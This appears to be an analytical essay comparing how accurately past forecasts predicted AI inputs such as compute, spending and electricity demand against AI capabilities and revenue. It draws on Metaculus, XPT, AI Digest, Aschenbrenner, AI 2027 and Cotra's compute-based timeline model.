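Utilities have little reason to reject doubtful requests. Regulated US utilities generally earn a return on the money they invest, so a higher forecast supports a larger and more profitable building program. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that utilities' five-year spending plans grew by 20 percent in a year. Regulators also fear blackouts more than spare capacity, at least until customers' bills rise. These incentives were much the same in 2022, when the forecasts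 were too low, so they can't be the whole explanation. The difference since then is that utilities can point to more requests.

Some states now make it expensive for data centers to request more power than they need. Under AEP's tariff in Ohio, large data centers must pay for up to 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. This gives developers a good reason to request only what they need, which should make the requests more useful as forecasts.

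### Demand that the grid does not see

Some data centers generate their own electricity, which grid figures can miss. Wilson and colleagues cite data from the research firm Wood Mackenzie showing that the 9 percent of planned US data centers with on-site power make up a third of planned capacity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has about 350 MW of on-site gas generation, and xAI has a permit for 15 gas turbines at Colossus 2. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, has stopped including new data centers in its forecasts because it expects them to generate their own power.

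A forecast of AI's electricity use could therefore be accurate even if a grid demand forecast based on it was too high. The largest AI sites are the most likely to cause this mismatch, because they need the most power and are least able to wait for a grid connection.

Modeled figures include on-site power because they are based on chips rather than meter readings, but they can overstate U.S. demand by counting chips installed abroad. Smith and colleagues found no data on where customers install the custom AI chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, so they assumed that all of them go to the United States, although Google rents out some of its chips from data centers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Reducing shipments of all AI chips by 15 percent, partly to allow for this, lowers their 2030 forecast from 649 to 578 TWh. The forecast rises to 782 TWh if servers that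 answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle than Smith and colleagues assumed.

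## Were forecasts of inputs more accurate than forecasts of capabilities?

Forecasts of inputs were not clearly more accurate than forecasts of capabilities. People who forecast about a year ahead typically missed by a few months of progress, whether they were predicting test scores, computing power or capital spending. Over longer periods, both kinds of forecast have sometimes missed by years. Inputs look easier to predict partly because many input forecasts covered only a few months, and partly because outsiders can't measure training compute precisely enough to detect modest errors.

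The fairest comparison uses forecasts of inputs and capabilities made by the same people at about the same time, so that skill and information are the same for both. Few such sets of forecasts exist, and none covers training compute, spending and capabilities equally well.

### The Metaculus tournament

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because one crowd answered every question on one platform. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto sorted them into four categories: benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), compute, the number of papers in particular research fields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' market value.

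He tested for bias by finding the percentile of the community's forecast at which each outcome fell. If the community gave a 30 percent chance to values below the true one, the outcome was at the 30th percentile. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and across the whole tournament they were. But benchmark outcomes tended to fall at high percentiles, so forecasters expected too little progress, while outcomes for compute and publications fell at low ones.

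This method shows the direction of the errors better than their size. On a question about COCO, a test of finding objects in images, the median forecast was 57.4 points and the middle half of the forecast ran from 57.3 to 57.6. The outcome, 58.7, was only 2 percent above the median but fell at the 97th percentile of the forecast, because the community had expected almost no change. Prieto found some of the biggest surprises in questions about compute and others in questions about text and image benchmarks.

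The compute questions covered chip price-performance and supercomputers, not training runs. Training runs have grown mainly because developers spend more, so forecasters could overestimate progress in chips and still underestimate how much companies would spend on them. On the questions about the largest training run and GPT-4, the Metaculus median was within a factor of two of the outcome.

The tournament's forecasts were also weak overall. They scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions. A score of zero is no better than a flat forecast. Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of how accurate forecasting was during the spending boom.

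### Benchmarks and budgets in 2022

Participants in the XPT forecast both test scores and spending on the largest AI experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities they gave to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
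| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models caused all four outcomes, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, their joint chance would have been about 1 in 30,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually captured.

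The XPT's spending forecasts are hard to compare with these probabilities. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was too low by a factor of 1.1 to 5.1, depending on the definition of cost, and nobody has published the probability they gave to the actual figure. The superforecasters' forecasts were lower than the experts' for spending and for all four capabilities.

Individual participants did no better on the 38 resolved questions than two mechanical rules, one repeating the latest value and the other extending the recent trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Neither description fits AI between 2022 and 2025, so the result doesn't show that either rule would have won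 on the AI questions alone, and the rule that repeated the latest value lost on the cost of the largest run.

Forecasters in an earlier contest were even further off on capabilities. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best models then scored about 7 percent on one of them, MATH, and the forecasters expected 52 percent by mid-2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, about three years early. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that the first year's results were at the far high end of the forecast distributions, and that he and experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress.

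Some of the forecasters' overconfidence came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But a participant who noted this in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* still thought it 90 percent likely that Minerva's score would have exceeded the 95th percentile of a forecast made without the limit. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own later predictions were the best calibrated of those he compared. Hypermind participants also forecast how much compute different countries and organizations would use, but Steinhardt left those questions out of his evaluation, so it does not directly compare forecasts of inputs and capabilities.

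### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Most were early in their careers, and half of the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Quantity | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80 percent intervals that contained the outcome |
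|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

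Respondents gave 80 percent intervals, which should contain the outcome about 80 percent of the time. On average, 81 percent of the intervals contained the outcome on the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent did on revenue.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a jump in the score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percent below the final score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 percent above it. OpenAI's reported score was also higher than Epoch AI found in its own tests of o3, which gave at most 18.7 percent.

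Revenue is neither an input nor a capability, although it helps pay for inputs. The survey had no questions on compute or capital spending. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the $4.7 billion they saw, but that starting figure included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Growth of 3.4-fold from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the error therefore came from the outdated starting point and the other half from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

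Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. For the end of 2026, she forecast a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark results and revenue of $110 billion a year for the three companies. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index in September 2026. Her revenue forecast will probably be too low again, because in August Reuters reported that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion.

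### Two scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) combined forecasts of inputs with a claim about capabilities. He expected the compute of the largest training runs to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that rate gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. He expected the largest clusters of 2026 to contain about a million H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. He forecast about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, although not all of that is for AI.

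His forecasts of inputs were all too low, by factors of about 1.4 to 1.6. His revenue forecast was too high if it meant a single company, as it appears to. He expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest reported rate that summer was Anthropic's $65 billion. The combined rate for OpenAI and Anthropic was slightly above $100 billion.

Aschenbrenner's main claim about capabilities was that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That deadline has not passed, so the claim cannot be scored yet, though his forecasts of inputs can be scored years earlier. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the research priorities.

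*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, provides a better comparison because it contains numerical predictions about several subjects, which the group later graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a pace for each prediction, where 100 percent means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65 percent.

Compute did better than that, with the writers judging its growth to be mostly on pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging all 15 gives 75 percent, while averaging by category, which counts compute once, gives 58 to 66 percent. The writers preferred to give compute less weight because most of their uncertainty was about what abilities a given amount of compute would produce.

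They identified the largest training run as a possible exception, estimating with "extremely wide uncertainty" that no leading company had completed a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, in which Grok 4 is only about 25 percent above the later estimate for GPT-4.5.

The scenario's capability forecasts had mixed results. It forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5 percent. It also forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes four times out of five. Progress on this measure was at 66 percent of the pace shown in the published graph. However, the graph contained an error, and progress was at 104 percent of the pace in the forecasting model behind it.

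The lowest score, 17 percent, was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. A reviewer at the newsletter Second Thoughts took this to mean that actual uplift was only 17 percent of the prediction. Two of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replied that the low score came mostly from lowering their estimate of uplift for early 2025, when the scenario began. Their forecast of the rate of improvement was much more accurate than their estimate of the starting level.

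### The errors side by side

The table expresses the error in each forecast as a length of time, based on assumed growth rates. These are five-fold a year for compute, 3.5-fold for training cost, 3.2-fold for cluster size, 1.7 to 1.8-fold for capital spending and 4.8-fold for combined AI revenue. For Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast, the rate is his own, a doubling every six months, and for OpenAI's revenue it is 3.6-fold a year.

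Benchmark scores have a maximum, so they don't grow by a constant factor. For the AI Digest survey, the time error is instead the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the year's actual gain, which assumes steady progress through the year. Cybench scores rose 47 points in 2025 and the forecast was 20 points too low, so the forecast was about 0.4 years behind (20 ÷ 47).

| Forecast | Looked ahead | Outcome ratio | Time error |
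|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Metaculus: largest run to about the end of 2021 | up to a year | 0.8 | 0.1 years ahead |
| Metaculus: most expensive run of 2023 | half a year | 1.4 | 0.3 years behind |
| Analysts: hyperscaler capex in 2025 | 1 year | 1.4 | 0.7 years behind |
| Aschenbrenner: largest run by July 2025 | 1.1 years | 1.6 | 0.3 years behind |
| XPT superforecasters: most expensive run by the end of 2024 | 2.2 years | 1.1 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 1.3 years behind |
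| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster in 2026 | 2.4 years | 1.5 | 0.4 years behind |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment in 2026 | 2.5 years | 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.6 years behind |
| **Capabilities** | | | |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified | under half a year | no ratio | over 0.5 years ahead |
| *AI 2027*: METR time horizon | about 0.7 years | no ratio | 0 to 0.2 years ahead |
| AI Digest: RE-Bench and FrontierMath | 1 year | no ratio | up to 0.1 years behind |
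| AI Digest: OSWorld | 1 year | no ratio | 0.3 years behind |
| AI Digest: Cybench | 1 year | no ratio | 0.4 years behind |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified | 1 year | no ratio | 0.3 to 0.8 years ahead |
| Hypermind: MATH in 2025 | 4 years | no ratio | 3 years behind |
| **Revenue** | | | |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI at the end of 2025 | about 0.7 years | 1.1 | 0.1 years behind |
| AI Digest: three companies at the end of 2025 | 1 year | 1.9 | 0.4 years behind |
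| Aschenbrenner: one company in mid-2026 | 2 years | 0.65 | 0.3 years ahead |

Among forecasts that looked about a year ahead or less, errors were 0.1 to 0.7 years for inputs and almost zero to 0.8 years for capabilities. The difference between those ranges isn't meaningful, because there were so few forecasts and the same people made several of them. Nearly all the input forecasts were too low, while the only forecasts that clearly overestimated a capability were the two for SWE-bench Verified.

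### Shorter horizons

Some of the most accurate input forecasts covered only a short period, such as the Metaculus forecast of the most expensive run of 2023 and companies' guidance for the year under way. Comparing them with a four-year forecast of MATH scores makes inputs look far easier to forecast than they are.

Prieto found no evidence that the tournament's forecasts were worse on questions that looked further ahead, but his test was too imprecise to settle whether they were. The 95 percent interval for the effect of horizon runs from −0.002 to +0.002 points per day. Over a year, that is 0.73 points either way, slightly more than the tournament's average advantage over a flat forecast. Most of the questions also looked less than about two years ahead.

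Input forecasts lose most of their apparent advantage in accuracy when they are compared with capability forecasts over the same horizon. AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark results for 2025, and analysts forecast that year's capital spending. The respondents were further off than the analysts only on SWE-bench Verified, and only if progress is measured from o3's score.

The evidence for longer horizons favors input forecasts slightly more. Cotra's 2020 forecast of the largest run in 2025 was within 25 percent of Grok 4's compute, and no five-year benchmark forecast in these records was nearly as accurate. But extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling time for compute predicted a run of Grok 4's size three to four and a half years too early, an error at least as large as Hypermind's on MATH. If Cotra's forecast represented inputs and Hypermind's represented capabilities, the choice of forecasts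 would determine the result.

Benchmarks also don't last long enough to test long-range forecasts fairly. FrontierMath didn't exist until late 2024. The AI Futures Project wrote that it had made no predictions in *AI 2027* for most of the benchmarks it now considers important, because they did not yet exist. FLOP and dollars meant the same thing in 2020 as in 2025, so forecasters can use them for predictions ten years ahead, whereas they usually can't know which benchmarks will matter by then.

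### Vaguer questions

Badly defined questions, rather than poor foresight, could explain a poor record on capabilities, but this is less likely for scored benchmarks. A question about a MATH score has a clearer answer than one about the cost of the largest training run, which depends heavily on how cost is defined.

Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may account for some of the apparent overestimate of coding ability. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, below both the 85 percent forecast in *AI 2027* and the 88 percent that AI Digest's respondents expected. Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that faulty tests were the explanation, citing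 error rates of 5 to 10 percent and noting that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

OSWorld's tasks keep changing. Its maintainers altered most of them in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. The score of 72.6 percent at the end of the year may therefore not be fully comparable with the 24.5 percent at the start.

Questions about abilities that matter outside a test are the vaguest. AI Digest's respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings, which the company decides itself. They gave a 60 percent chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. They gave 40 percent to a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question had no answer.

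Even the current size of uplift, the speed-up people get from AI tools, is in dispute. AI Futures Project cites a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding. A forecast could be right by one of these measures and wrong by the other. Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 is similarly hard to check, because the result depends on the work and on who judges it.

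Removing vague questions makes capability forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the remaining questions cover only skills that someone has turned into a test. Predicting benchmark scores well does not show that forecasters can predict what models will do in a workplace. Input forecasts have less of this problem, because capital spending, for example, is itself what forecasters want to know.

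### Outcomes that rest on estimates

Most outcome figures for training compute are themselves estimates, and some rest on the same assumptions as the forecasts. A forecast that extends Epoch AI's trend will therefore tend to agree with Epoch AI's estimates, even if both are wrong.

The size of the uncertainty is an equally serious problem. Compute estimates for closed models are commonly off by a factor of two, which is as large as most of the input errors in the table. If Grok 4 used the 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP that normal utilization implies, Aschenbrenner's outcome ratio would be between 0.8 and 1.4, and nobody could tell whether his forecast was too high or too low. *AI 2027*'s forecast of the largest run had to be graded against the forecasters' own guess about what had happened.

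Capital spending avoids this difficulty because companies publish audited figures, so it is the best test of whether inputs were forecast more accurately than capabilities. The results depend on who made the forecast. Meta's own guidance for 2025 was about three to four months behind, similar to AI Digest's respondents on OSWorld. The analysts' consensus was further behind than the survey's median on any benchmark, even though analysts follow these companies professionally and most of the respondents were hobbyists.

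## Does a correct forecast of inputs yield a correct forecast of capabilities?

A correct forecast of inputs does not guarantee a correct forecast of capabilities. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast the compute of the largest known training run of 2025 to within 25 percent, but the same model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She moved the date to 2040 in 2022, and many forecasters now expect such AI around 2030. Nobody has built it yet, so people who call her date a "miss" are comparing it with newer forecasts, not with an outcome.

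### From money to capability

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable when

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute.

An error in any of the four quantities shifts the forecast date by ln(error) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute) years. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's inputs roughly implied, a tenfold error moves the date by 1.8 years. An error in a growth rate matters more because the error gets larger every year.

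### Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress

Alexander blames most of the miss on the growth rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 percent a year. The rate is 200 percent a year, a tripling, based on Epoch AI's figures. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. The 65-fold difference equals about 2.6 years of compute growth at five-fold a year.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test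 like this one but could not yet measure progress toward a transformative model.

Without that adjustment, her source implied a 13-fold gain over five years, so on a logarithmic scale the adjustment accounts for about a third of her error and the source for the rest. Alexander attributes the source's share to its choice of test. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks.

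A gap of 2.6 years is much too small to move the forecast from 2050 to 2030. Alexander's explanation works only if the faster rate continues for many more years, and Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms. The table shows a simplified version of her model for the route she considered most likely, which required 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would halve this requirement every two years, up to a 1,000-fold reduction. Her spending and price inputs give 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, growing 1.9-fold a year afterwards.

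| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the compute becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve three-fold a year, same ceiling | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve three-fold a year, no ceiling | 2032 |
| Required compute 10,000 times lower | 2032 |
| Cotra's route for short tasks (10^31 FLOP) | 2035 |
| No ceiling, and compute grows five-fold a year from Grok 4 | end of 2029 |

These dates are earlier than her overall median because she averaged several routes, some far more demanding, and left a 10 percent chance that none would work. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single date. Correcting only the rate does not change the date, because algorithms reach the 1,000-fold ceiling before 2043 either way. Without the ceiling, the date moves 11 years, but algorithms would have to become more than 700,000 times as efficient as in 2020.

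### How much compute does transformative AI need?

Alexander's critics argue that estimating the required compute was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it wrong. They say that multiplying rough guesses works only if each guess is within a small factor of the truth, and that averaging several guesses does not help if none has much to do with how AI develops. They often cite her estimate based on all the computation in the history of animal evolution, most of which took place in nematode worms.

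Alexander answers that the strangest estimates hardly matter because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible estimate, a system the size of a human brain trained on tasks lasting hours to days, gives almost the same date. He adds that the choice of task length makes little difference when the total gap is about twelve orders of magnitude.

His point about cancelling is fair, but it shows only that the average was close to the middle estimate, which may itself be wrong. The point about task length is weaker. Cotra's central figures for short, medium and long tasks were about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, a span of seven orders of magnitude. In the simplified model, the short-task figure gives 2035 with her other inputs unchanged.

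Cotra's change of mind in 2022 also supports the critics. The first reason she gave was that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, a lower bar than automating nearly all remote work. She also put more weight on training on short tasks. Both changes lowered her estimate of the compute required.

The best evidence on how to divide the blame comes from a later model. Davidson's 2023 model, which adds AI systems speeding up AI research to Cotra's approach, predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Alexander writes that Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. Crox's post, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, describes two changes, and only one of them concerns inputs:

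| Change to Davidson's model | Predicted date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Required effective compute falls from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 also allows for slower growth in compute and algorithms after 2025. Lowering the requirement moved the date by about eight years, compared with five or six for faster inputs, so Alexander's account leaves out the larger change.

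Crox's lower requirement also rests on judgment. He assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes a million-fold increase in effective compute. He acknowledges that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to ground in data. If those systems were less useful than he thought, the requirement is higher and the date is later.

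### One model, three sets of inputs

The model into which Hadshar put the XPT forecasts, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, estimates the required compute from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. She left that method unchanged, so the spread in dates comes from the inputs:

| | Epoch AI's defaults | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
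| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34 to 91% | 6 to 20% | 6 to 11% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | not asked | 16% | 3.75% |

Algorithmic progress caused almost as much of the spread as spending growth did. The starting level of spending mattered much less. The experts and Epoch AI both put it at $60 million, but their dates are 16 years apart.

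The tournament's question about algorithms had the same weakness as Cotra's source. It asked how much more efficiently developers would be able to match AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. One team calculated that extending the past trend would give a 382-fold gain by 2024, but others doubted that such growth could last. Another team noticed that nobody seemed to have submitted a new result to OpenAI's public record of the measure. Even if forecasters were right to expect little progress on an old image test, Hadshar would have put too low a figure into a model of language systems.

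The last two rows of the table show how much of the disagreement is not about inputs. Even with the superforecasters' slow growth rates, the model gives a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, 14 times their own estimate. Better forecasts of spending and algorithms would not have changed their minds, because they must have doubted the model itself. Either they thought the amount of compute it specifies would not be enough, or they did not believe that any AI would speed up economic growth as much as the definition requires.

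### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra had only one recent study of algorithmic progress to work from. Many more estimates now exist, but they disagree widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects most of them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a newer and higher estimate.

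| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, data from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, data from 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | none |
| Epoch AI's overall best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

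Ho and colleagues' figures come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). People with different data have also given lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Dario Amodei's guess of about four-fold a year and a study of model prices that found about three-fold.

Most of these estimates fit a line to the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute. Few models qualify, and many of their compute figures are uncertain. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, by one estimate, used a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by an absurd 5^12, or 244 million-fold, in a year. Epoch AI discards such cases, but they show how much a line through a few points can depend on one uncertain compute figure.

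Estimates of efficiency also depend on the period and the definition used. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while MIRI's includes post-training, which improved quickly after 2023. A model that copies the behavior of a larger one also looks very efficient if the count leaves out the larger model's compute.

These differences are so large that even a precise forecast of training compute leaves effective compute very uncertain. If training compute grows five-fold a year and algorithms improve between two- and 50-fold, effective compute grows between 10- and 250-fold. A million-fold increase would take six years at the slowest rate and two and a half at the fastest. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, which is the best guess, rather than three-fold, Cotra's error on algorithms over five years would equal 6.3 years of compute growth instead of 2.6.

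Part of the measured progress in algorithms may also come from compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared language models built on the transformer, the design now in general use, with models built on the older LSTM design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating these trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its amount of training text.

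If that is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from using a few old inventions at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a related review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should then expect slower algorithmic progress too, and multiplying the two trends as if they were independent would give dates that are too early. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the authors extrapolated the result by five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks produced most of the recent gains.

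### The largest run and the most capable model

By 2025 the size of a training run had become a poor guide to how capable the model would be. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale by fitting 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their method uses no information about compute, so it allows a fair comparison:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
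| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, later 4 × 10^26 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | 2.26 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | very likely less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and scored a full year's progress higher, probably with less training compute. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 2.16, above GPT-4.5. Ranking the models in the table by their actual compute would have put GPT-5 in the wrong place.

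The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning explains part of this. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes GPT-5's apparently modest pretraining as some evidence that OpenAI expected better returns from reinforcement learning. This weaker link between capability and total compute may be temporary. According to Epoch AI, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at its recent pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing capacity.

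Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which training compute does not include. Two models with identical training runs can perform very differently if one works on a problem for a minute and the other for a second. Alexander sees a bend around 2024, when this technique appeared, in the trend of how long a task AI can complete, but he doubts that it was large enough to matter much for a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude. It matters a great deal for a forecast of next year's models.

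Developers can transfer capability from a large model to a smaller one through distillation, which means training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI may have partly distilled its o3 model from GPT-4.5. If so, some of o3's capability came from GPT-4.5's huge training run, although o3's own run was smaller.

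Some forecasters now estimate the required compute from what AI systems can already do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's measurements of task length to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. A forecaster still has to guess how long a task such a system must handle. The AI Futures team has guessed between a few weeks and a few months for AI that could seriously speed up its own development. Ho and colleagues estimate that the manageable task length grows about 7.6-fold a year, a rate at which going from two weeks to six months would take about 15 months. That is a much smaller uncertainty than the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's compute estimates for short and long tasks, provided that METR's tasks resemble the work that matters.
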